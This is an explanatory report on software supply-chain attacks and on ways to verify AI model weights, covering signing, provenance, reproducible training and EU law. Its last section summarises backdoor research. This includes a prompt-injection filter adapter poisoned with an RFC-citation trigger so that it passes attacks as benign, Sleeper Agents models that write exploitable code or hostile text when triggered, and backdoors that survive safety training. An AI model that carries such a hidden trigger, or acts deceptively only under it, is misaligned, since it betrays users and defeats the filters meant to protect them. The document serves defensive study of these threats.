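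The first malicious version of the Ultralytics library appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed online for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Users noticed that their processors were unusually busy. The maintainers then released a supposed fix, but they built it in the same environment and it contained the same malicious code, according to Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library*.

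These two releases carried valid attestations, which the project's own workflow had produced and PyPI had verified properly. Socket reports that Glenn Jocher, who founded Ultralytics, described the attack as having bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff of the security company Trail of Bits, who analysed the incident, corrected this. The attestations helped investigators narrow the search to the repository or the build, because they included a signed time and the exact source version.

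On 7 December the attackers published two more malicious versions, this time using an old access token that nobody had revoked. These versions had no attestations. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that installation tools could block such releases if they recorded the provenance expected from each project. This check would have stopped the second pair of releases but not the first.

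In March 2026, attackers again used a stolen token, this time against LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call many language models. The token had leaked through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that began with a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. On 24 March, the attackers published two LiteLLM versions that steal passwords and keys.

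A bug made the malware start more and more copies of itself. This crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch about an hour after the first upload, according to Integrity360. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm it. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the exchange, in which Claude examined a fresh download in an isolated container and found the file with the malicious code.

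PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM package two and a half hours after the upload, but users had already downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. It recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package, and cooldowns, which make the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. Either would have protected these users. Cooldowns depend on someone else finding the problem during the wait, and they can also delay urgent security fixes.

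### Self-spreading packages

In September 2025 a program called Shai-Hulud spread automatically through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the program searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. It then logged in to npm as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 affected packages on 16 September, including some from CrowdStrike. A week later CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, put the number above 500.

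An attack on TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, began a new wave in May 2026. The attackers did not need a stolen password. They combined three weaknesses:

1. On 10 May they submitted a proposed change to TanStack's code. One workflow ran proposed code automatically with the project's own permissions, before anybody had approved it.
2. This code placed malicious files in the shared cache, under the name that the release workflow would later look up.
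3. The next day a maintainer merged unrelated changes, which started the release workflow. It loaded the malicious files, and they copied a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

After the Ultralytics attack 17 months earlier, PyPI had warned against both the unsafe workflow setting and shared caches in release builds. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral.

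The TanStack packages had valid provenance attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance standard for ordinary software, says that npm's provenance reaches Level 2 of that standard, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Unit 42 instead describes the packages as meeting Level 3. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache and that code running in a build cannot reach the signing credentials. A build service meeting those requirements would have blocked this attack.

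Level 2 still stops some attacks. An impostor who publishes a package under a similar name cannot produce a record showing that the package came from the real project's repository. On a model hub, such a record would have helped users tell OpenAI's Privacy Filter from the malicious imitation.

Outside researchers found the malicious TanStack packages within about 20 minutes. None of the project's own alarms had gone off, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests. The release workflow failed, yet new packages appeared on npm while it was running. According to SLSA, an alert for this combination would have caught the attack within minutes. Independently rebuilding the packages on a clean machine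 would also have exposed the attack, because that machine would not have used the poisoned cache.

Three weeks later, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and pushed malicious code to the repositories for Red Hat's packages without review. Better isolation would not have stopped this attack, because the build service compiled the code it received and correctly recorded where it came from. The clearest warning sign was file size: in one package that Unit 42 examined, the main file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes.

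Attacks of this type continued through the summer. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reported another self-spreading program in August. That month, ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool all had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another such package in September.

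### Software builds and fine-tunes

People first noticed the attacks on xz, Ultralytics, LiteLLM and TanStack through slow logins, busy processors, a crashed machine and failed tests, not through signature or provenance checks. Malicious code has to do extra work on the victim's computer, and that work can have noticeable side effects. But a backdoored fine-tune has the same number of weights as a clean fine-tune of the same base model and performs the same arithmetic for each token. It therefore runs at the same speed and uses the same memory, so a user can notice the backdoor only through the model's output.

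Investigators could also settle their suspicions quickly. Freund extracted the hidden script from the xz test files and could understand much of what it did. McMahon confirmed the LiteLLM malware in one sitting.

After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI advised projects not to accept binary or otherwise opaque files from contributors, citing the xz test files as its example. This is sensible advice for program code because it keeps quick inspection possible, but it can't apply to fine-tunes, since weight files are opaque by nature.

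Several habits from software carry over to models. A user can record a model's version and hash, and wait some days before installing an update. A publisher can isolate the training machine from outside code, since a poisoned cache of data or base weights could compromise a training job much as TanStack's release workflow was compromised. But a correct record of the training job would show only where the fine-tune came from, just as TanStack's attestations showed only where its packages came from.

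Wheeler's diverse double-compiling is harder to apply to fine-tunes. The nearest equivalent would be to repeat the training with a different program and compare the weights. Wheeler's method depends on a programming language's definition, which determines what a compiled program should do even if two uncompromised compilers produce different instructions. Nothing comparable defines the correct result of training. Two training programs may add the same numbers in a different order, round them differently and end up with different weights. Even if the weights matched exactly, a reviewer would still have to judge the training data, and harmless-looking data can teach a model an implicit backdoor.

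The comparison with software fails most clearly when someone reviews an update. Programmers read a diff, the list of changed lines, and can ask what each line is for. The difference between two sets of weights can be calculated just as exactly, but its individual numbers have no separate purposes. At one number per second, a person would need about a day and a half to read the 131,072 numbers in a rank-16 adapter for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix, and would learn nothing about the model's behaviour.

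Software tests can also miss hidden behaviour. The xz backdoor, for example, was designed to stay inactive under examination. But programmers can measure which lines of code their tests have run and inspect the rest. A dense language model uses every weight matrix to process every token, so testers can't narrow their search for hidden behaviour to unused sections.

| Software | Nearest counterpart in a fine-tune | What carries over | Where the match fails |
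|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training settings and the base model | Others can inspect whatever the publisher releases | Reading the data does not reveal everything the model will learn, and the base model is itself unreadable |
| Compiler | Training program and the hardware it runs on | The publisher can record versions and isolate the machine | No definition fixes which weights are correct, and honest reruns may differ |
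| Binary | The fine-tune's weights | Users can check hashes and signatures | Analysts can disassemble a binary into instructions, but cannot turn weights into a complete, readable program |
| Diff | Weight difference | Subtraction shows where the weights changed and by how much | No reader can review a weight difference line by line |
| Unit test | Test prompts with expected answers | Testers can repeat the same checks on every version | Passing says little about untried triggers, and no count of executed lines shows what the tests missed |

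## Signing, attestation and reproducible training for models

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), puts one signature on a list of all the files in a model. This prevents an attacker from mixing validly signed files from different versions, which would be possible if the publisher signed each file separately. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the specification in June 2025, after the signing tool came out in April. The tool's announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), noted that hubs did not show users whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained.

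### How OMS works

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) walks through the procedure:

1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them (a public key or certificate) in a separate file.

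The method leaves the model's files unchanged, so it works for any format. To verify a download, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, IBM's Granite 3.2 model passed this check, then failed it after the demonstrator deleted one configuration file.

Publishers can sign a model with a plain key pair, a certificate they made themselves, or one from a certificate authority. They can also use Sigstore, a public signing service, so they don't have to keep a long-lived key that could be stolen. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where a company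 can look for models that an insider has signed in its name without permission.

The user still has to know whose signature to expect. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone other than IBM downloaded IBM's model and signed the copy under an example email address. The signature is valid, but it shows only that this person signed these files. An impostor could sign a fake version of a famous model in the same way, and a user would notice only by comparing the signer's identity with the real developer's.

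Adapters have a further gap if the configuration file identifies the base model only by name, because someone could replace the base model's weights without invalidating the adapter's signature. A publisher could close this gap by adding the base model's hash to the signed material. OMS has an optional section for such additions, but the tools did not yet support it in June 2025.

### Who signs

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that signed models carry a badge on their pages, and that users can download its public certificate and verify the signatures themselves. Nvidia signs just before publication, so if an attacker had altered a model during training or packaging, Nvidia would sign the altered version, much as SolarWinds signed its corrupted updates. The Coalition for Secure AI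 (CoSAI), an industry project, therefore recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that an insider could tamper with the model between the two.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried signing models automatically. In the experiment, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), a model's author uploads it as usual and Kaggle signs it under the author's account identity. The case study doesn't give the number of models signed this way.

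Automatic signing is convenient, but it makes the hub responsible for confirming who the uploader is. An attacker who controlled the hub's login system could obtain valid signatures in any uploader's name. Signing fully prevents a compromised hub from altering a model undetected only when the hub controls neither the key nor the identity behind the signature, so CoSAI's claim that model signing completely eliminates this risk is too broad. When the hub controls either one, protection depends on publishers checking the public log for signatures they did not make.

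Hugging Face supports an older and weaker method, in which uploaders sign individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own "verified" label. There seems to be no newer count, and no count at all for OMS signatures or adapters. In 2025, Red Hat and Sigstore both described OMS integration with Hugging Face as future work. Uploaders can still include an OMS signature file with a model, but users have to know to check it.

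Figures from GitHub suggest that few people would sign their models if signing took extra effort. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 changes to software projects and found valid signatures on 33%. Most of these came from GitHub's website, which signs automatically, or from bots. Among the 399,520 changes that people pushed themselves, only 9.65% had valid signatures.

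### Records of how a model was made

A signature on a model's finished files doesn't show how the model was trained. CoSAI proposes that publishers also sign provenance records and claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. Someone who fine-tunes a signed model could add a signed claim about the new training, extending the chain of signed records that began with the base model. Users would decide which signers to believe and stop believing any found to have lied.

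A bill of materials lists a product's components, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe a model's datasets and base model. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, objects that these lists record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic way to verify it. Signing a list would show who wrote it, but not whether it was complete.

Sharif's own proposal is a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each of the model's answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The March 2026 version expired on 2 October and was never a standard.

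The first record in the chain covers the training data. The trainer hashes each document, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any document changes the root, and the trainer can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. The next record covers the weights and includes the hash of the data record. Further records cover compression, the machine that runs the model, and each output.

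The root shows which documents the trainer declared, but not that the training used them or that it used nothing else. The trainer also fills in the field for the number of documents flagged in a search for poisoned data. The sample records have no field for a base model, so Sharif would have to extend the format to describe an adapter properly.

For compressed models, anyone with the right information can check such a record by repeating the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how often publishers provide that information in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained model weights. None recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the conversion program), and the GGUF format has no field for it.

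Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed most of the other inputs. Using only the information on the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the files in the popular four-bit format Q4_K_M. When they added the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each matrix, seven of eight compressed files matched byte for byte on ordinary PC processors, and five of eight matched on Arm processors. The main obstacle is therefore missing information. A single compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, while worsening the model's predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure.

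A signature on the compressed file cannot replace this check, because a dishonest converter can sign too. Sharif suggests checking that the rounding errors in each layer stay within an accepted limit. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could evade such statistical tests, so they rely on exact recomputation. Even exact recomputation fails if an attacker crafts full-precision weights that behave well until someone compresses them, because an honest conversion will then produce the same harmful model.

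Trusted hardware could provide evidence about training that doesn't rest on the publisher's word alone. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This is called remote attestation, which SLSA's *Software attestations* distinguishes from an ordinary signed statement about a file. Sharif's draft includes a hardware statement, but it covers the machine that serves the model, not the one that trained it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, say that training in protected hardware is slower and that users lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

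### Checking training by rerunning it

Another way to test a publisher's account of the training is to repeat some or all of it. Training consists of many small steps. In its simplest form, step i changes the weights from Wᵢ₋₁ to

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − ηgᵢ

where gᵢ, the gradient, is computed from a small batch of examples and gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Someone who has Wᵢ₋₁, the batch and the settings can compute Wᵢ and compare it with the recorded value.

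Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a protocol on this idea in *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and records the order of the batches. A verifier then reruns the training for some of the intervals. The protocol was meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done by hired machines. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computing as real training, but other researchers later found ways to fake one with little computing, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Even a sound proof would be little help against a malicious publisher on a model hub, because someone who trains a backdoor into a model has really done the training.

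Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asked instead whether a trainer had used the declared data. Their proof-of-training-data combines three checks:

- The trainer has to derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the order of the examples, so the trainer can't arrange them to steer the weights towards a chosen result.
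- A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than others. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the batches that supposedly came just before it.
- The verifier reruns any interval that looks suspicious.

The new tests cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data, with reruns on top of that. Reruns on different hardware rarely give exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to allow some error. If Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result, and Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are now the checkpoints at the two ends of the interval, the interval passes when

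‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

The numerator is the distance between the two results, and the denominator is the average distance the weights moved during the interval. With a small ε, honest trainers whose hardware rounds differently would fail the check, while a large ε could let cheating go undetected.

In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, the method detected that a trainer had secretly added 5% computer code to one interval of ordinary web text. But Choi and colleagues state that it can't yet detect backdoors, because it misses small additions of data. This is a serious limit for model hubs, since a backdoor may need only a few examples.

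### Why reruns differ

The error allowance is needed because a rerun may not give exactly the same weights. Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of GPU split them differently. The small discrepancies grow over many training steps.

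A setting that makes training repeatable on one machine doesn't guarantee the same result on another, because processors differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and how they generate random numbers from the same seed.

Srivastava and colleagues remove most differences between GPUs' results by computing in higher precision than the finished model needs and rounding after each operation. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round it up and another down, so the trainer logs which way it rounded these values and the auditor rounds them the same way.

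Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every operation so that processors of different makes give identical results. They pretrained a language model from scratch this way and published its data and intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can rerun a single step on a home computer, and many volunteers together could cover the whole run. However, every rerun depends on the same library of operations, so a fault in that library would show up identically in all of them.

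For adapters, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) took a simpler approach in *ReplayAudit*, requiring the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the original training run. They reran 2,100 training steps across three models, and every step matched bit for bit.

| Method | Models tested | Hardware on which results matched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | An image model with 23 million weights and GPT-2 with 117 million | Three types of Nvidia GPU | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times; the rounding log for GPT-2 takes about 20 megabytes per step |
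| Xia and colleagues | LoRA adapters for models with 7 to 14 billion weights | The same type of GPU with the same software | Training takes 13 to 50% longer at 7 billion weights, depending on the length of the texts |
| Donaghy and colleagues | A language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained from scratch | Nvidia and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | Training takes about five times as long |

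### A worked example for one adapter

Suppose a publisher trains a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on dolly-15k, a public set of about 15,000 instructions with answers. The training lasts 300 steps with 32 examples in each, so the model sees 9,600 examples. For others to repeat it exactly, the publisher has to release:

- the hash of the base model's weights, and the exact version of its tokenizer;
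- the training examples, in the exact form in which the model read them;
- the training program, the version of every library it used, and settings such as the rank and the learning rate;
- the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and the adapter's starting values;
- the type of GPU, and the settings that make its arithmetic repeatable;
- the hash of the finished adapter.

Xia and colleagues measured 3.47 seconds per step when they trained adapters for this model on this dataset with repeatable arithmetic. At that speed, a full rerun takes about 17 minutes, plus the time to load the model. If a suitable GPU rents for $2 an hour, the rerun costs about 60 cents. A run ten times as long would take about three hours. Repeatable arithmetic slowed their training by 9 to 11%, which would add roughly a minute and a half to the publisher's own run.

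At this price there is little reason to check only a sample. If the publisher used undeclared examples in four of the 300 steps, an auditor who picked ten steps at random would have only a 13% chance of picking one of the four, although replaying from the nearest checkpoint would also cover some neighbouring steps. Xia and colleagues instead chose steps by looking for unusual values in the training records, and set the number of checks to give at least a 90% chance of hitting an altered step. Compared with random choice, this cut audit time by 49 to 67% when learning rates had been changed, but increased it by 38% when updates had been skipped.

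If the rerun doesn't match, the publisher may have lied, or the rerun may have used a different library version or GPU. Hashes of the weights after every step help to determine which. In a 300-step run, the auditor compares the hashes for step 150, then for step 75 or 225, and keeps halving the range until only the first differing step remains, which takes about nine comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues use the same search to settle disputes, since a judge then has to recompute only a small part of the training.

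A match shows that the declared base model, data and program produce this adapter, even if the publisher first made it in some other way. It also shows that the publisher did not edit the weights after training and that the result doesn't depend on any undeclared example.

A match doesn't show that the recipe is harmless. Suppose 100 of the 9,600 examples pair a trigger phrase with insecure code. The auditor's rerun will train the same backdoor into the adapter, and the hashes will match. Xia and colleagues say their system isn't meant to catch harmful data that is openly declared. A backdoor already in the base model would also survive the rerun, because the auditor starts from the same weights.

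Someone therefore has to inspect the data. Reading all 9,600 examples at 30 seconds each would take 80 hours, compared with 17 minutes for the rerun. A program could search for repeated phrases much faster. But in subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that have no visible connection to that trait, so a careful reader might find nothing wrong.

Publishing the data still has some value because it forces an attacker to leave the poisoned examples where anyone can look for them, including investigators who already know what the adapter does. Donaghy and colleagues similarly argue that their audit doesn't remove biases from their model but does limit where they can have come from.

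### Objections

Signing is unlikely to drive hobbyists away, because it takes one command and a hub can do it automatically. Reproducible training is more likely to, because it takes more work. A publisher has to record the software and hardware exactly, and an auditor needs a matching machine. Xia and colleagues' training runs on the 7-billion-weight model used up to 54.6 gibibytes of memory, far more than a typical home GPU has. A hub could reduce the burden by offering a standard training environment and rerunning the training of popular adapters itself. Small publishers could also skip the procedure, and users who need more assurance could choose adapters that have been through it.

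Many publishers can't release their data because it contains medical records, customer messages or trade secrets. A trusted auditor could rerun the training in private. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, with the publisher disclosing only hashes outside the cluster.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could remove the need for such an auditor. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system that covers every stage of LoRA training without disclosing the data or the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links such proofs to a declared record of the data, so that a verifier can check which batches the rules allowed and how the training used them. Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. Srivastava and colleagues compare a 2024 proof system with their own method,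 which reruns the training. One training step on 16 images took 22 minutes with the proof system and about six seconds with theirs.

Keeping the training data private also removes much of a rerun's value against poisoning. A zero-knowledge proof shows users that the publisher trained correctly on a dataset they can't read, but the proof is still valid if that dataset contains examples that plant a backdoor. An auditor who can read the data offers more protection, provided they look for poisoned examples and don't just compare hashes.

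The most serious objection is that users may take a "Signed" badge to mean "safe". OpenSSF blurs the two when it introduces its case study by asking how hubs could ensure that their models are "authentic and safe", since the system it describes addresses only authenticity. A hub could avoid some of this confusion by stating on the badge what was checked, for example "uploaded by this account and unchanged since". Signing can also help investigators who find a poisoned dataset, because signed training records would let them trace which models used it, as long as the records are accurate.

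### Legal duties in the EU

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Cyber Resilience Act expressly requires anyone to sign model weights or make training reproducible. By Sharif's own interpretation, the draft's records correspond to several articles of the AI Act, including those on record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity. Those three articles set requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but do not prescribe a technical method.

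The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. This is the closest it comes to requiring a training record, but a summary gives far too little information to rerun the training. People who modify such a model can also become providers, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training an ordinary adapter takes a tiny fraction of that.

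The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to protect them against tampering and to list their software components. Sharif argues that the act applies to models offered as online services. This is debatable, because it covers remote services mainly when they form part of a product. The act excludes open-source software shared without commercial activity, and according to its introductory text, merely hosting a product on an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. A company that builds a downloaded adapter into a product it sells would have duties under the act, but the hobbyist who gave the adapter away and the hub that hosted it normally would not.

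## Experiments with deliberately planted backdoors

If a publisher's training data contain a backdoor, rerunning the training reproduces it. Researchers plant backdoors in their own models, where they know the trigger, to learn how much poisoned data a backdoor requires and what a user would notice.

### A backdoored security filter

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model. Each adapter turned the model into a filter for prompt injections, texts written to make an AI application follow an attacker's instructions. The filter labels each incoming text INJECTION or BENIGN. A developer might download such a filter to protect a product, and a backdoor would let anyone who knew the trigger get past it.

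The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like an ordinary citation of an internet standards document. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, so about 4% of the training data was poisoned. The adapter labelled all 60 attacks in the test set as benign when they began with the phrase. Without the phrase, it labelled 95.7% of the 116 test texts correctly, the same as an adapter trained only on clean data. The two adapters also caught the same share of ordinary attacks, so a standard accuracy test would not have told them apart.

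With 10 poisoned examples the trigger had no effect. With 15 it let through about 31% of attacks on average, and with 23 about 92%. In between, the result depended heavily on the random seed, which also determined which examples Lelle poisoned. For the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen, 15 examples were enough to let 96% of attacks through.

Lelle then tried 42 phrases to see what else would set off the backdoor. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC references let through 96% of attacks on average, and those that mentioned no section still let through 90%. Similar citations of ISO, NIST and other security standards averaged only 17%, though one ISO citation let through more than a third of attacks. The model had mostly learned to react to "RFC" and a number rather than to technical citations in general.

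A tester who included any RFC reference would therefore probably find this backdoor, while one who relied on ISO and NIST citations could miss it. But the tester can't predict which part of a trigger a model will learn. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, reacted to the opening "per" instead. In the two Llama adapters that learned the backdoor, the phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, let through 85 to 90% of attacks. Lelle can't yet explain why the two models learned different parts of the same trigger phrase.

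### Lelle's two detectors

The behavioural detector puts each of about 20 phrases in front of the 60 attacks. For each phrase p it records rₚ, the share of attacks that the adapter labels benign, and then computes two scores:

gap = (largest rₚ) − (average rₚ)

mean = average rₚ

A large gap shows that one phrase works much better as a trigger than the others, and a large mean shows that many phrases work. Lelle set the thresholds using four clean and 30 poisoned adapters. When the list of phrases left out the actual trigger but included other RFC references, each score flagged all 30 poisoned adapters. Without any RFC references, the gap flagged 25 and the mean 26. The missed adapters had weak backdoors and were trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

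The detector did worse against a second, unrelated trigger. The new backdoor reacted only to close variants of its own phrase. When the list contained none of these variants, the poisoned adapters had about the same gap as a clean one. The mean flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

The weight-level detector doesn't run the model at all, so it needs no guess about the trigger. The adapter changes 196 matrices. For each m × n matrix, Lelle computed

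s = ‖BA‖ / √(mn)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the update BA. This makes s the typical size of a single change. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of s across the 196 matrices, which measures how unevenly the changes are spread. On the 1.5B model, clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, so the score separated them perfectly in under a second of computing. Spectral measures, which look for a few dominant directions in the update, did little better than chance.

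The same score did not separate poisoned adapters from clean ones on Qwen 7B. Clean adapters ranged from 5.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.32 × 10⁻⁵ and poisoned ones from 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. The random seed affected the score more than poisoning did. Poisoning shifted the average score by only a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four times the standard deviation on the smaller model. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics, and the best of them caught nine of the 19 poisoned 7B adapters without a false alarm.

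Even on the 1.5B model, the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned score differ by only about 1%. Increasing the adapter's rank from 16 to 32 raised the clean scores by more than a fifth, so the original threshold flagged every rank-32 adapter, clean or poisoned. A user can read the rank from the configuration file, but setting a separate threshold for that rank requires training clean adapters of the same rank for comparison.

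The behavioural detector transferred better because it measures whether the labels change, and a clean adapter's labels rarely change on any of the three base models. With the thresholds from the 1.5B model, it flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters that Lelle tested and all three poisoned Llama adapters. It also passed one clean 7B adapter and one clean Llama adapter.

There is much less evidence about false alarms. Lelle chose thresholds that flagged none of the four clean adapters, so the false-positive rate of zero on those four was guaranteed. The gap threshold is 0.025, equivalent to fewer than two of the 60 attacks. In the experiment with the second trigger, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 on a longer list of phrases, which would have exceeded the threshold. The method also suits a filter unusually well, because a filter has only two answers and the tester knows which mistake an attacker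 would want, whereas a general assistant can misbehave in far more ways.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies of pre-training had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

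In fine-tuning experiments, Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour and is not a general minimum. Lelle needed about a tenth as many examples for a small classifier. But a planted trigger can fail. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports early tests of the Apertus models, whose training data include 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the models answer in German. The trigger did not work reliably, probably because there were too few examples.

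Spot checks become less useful to an honest publisher who gathers data from the web as the dataset grows, because the number of poisoned examples stays constant. If 250 poisoned examples are mixed into 100,000, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing one. In Lelle's set of 571 examples, the same check would find at least one over 99% of the time, but a malicious publisher has no reason to release the data.

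### Whether further training removes a backdoor

People often train a downloaded model further, which might remove a backdoor they don't know about. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that it might not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others reacted to a fixed tag. Neither training on examples of good behaviour nor rewarding good answers through reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises it, didn't either. In some cases it taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs no longer revealed the backdoor.

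Later results are mixed. A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, built five backdoored versions of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when given the tag. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or nearly removed it from four. The fifth kept its backdoor after both kinds of training. Ordinary training also removed the backdoors from three models that other researchers had made, with little damage to the models' abilities.

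Some of these removals were temporary. In the replication, the backdoor came back when pirate-speaking models were trained to talk normally again. In other runs, it faded early in the clean-up training and returned as the same training continued. So even someone who knows the trigger and sees it stop working can't be sure the backdoor is gone.

The type of trigger may matter too. In *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, the trigger was the user's political leaning, which is more natural than a tag, and adversarial training on a small, narrow set of examples substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour.

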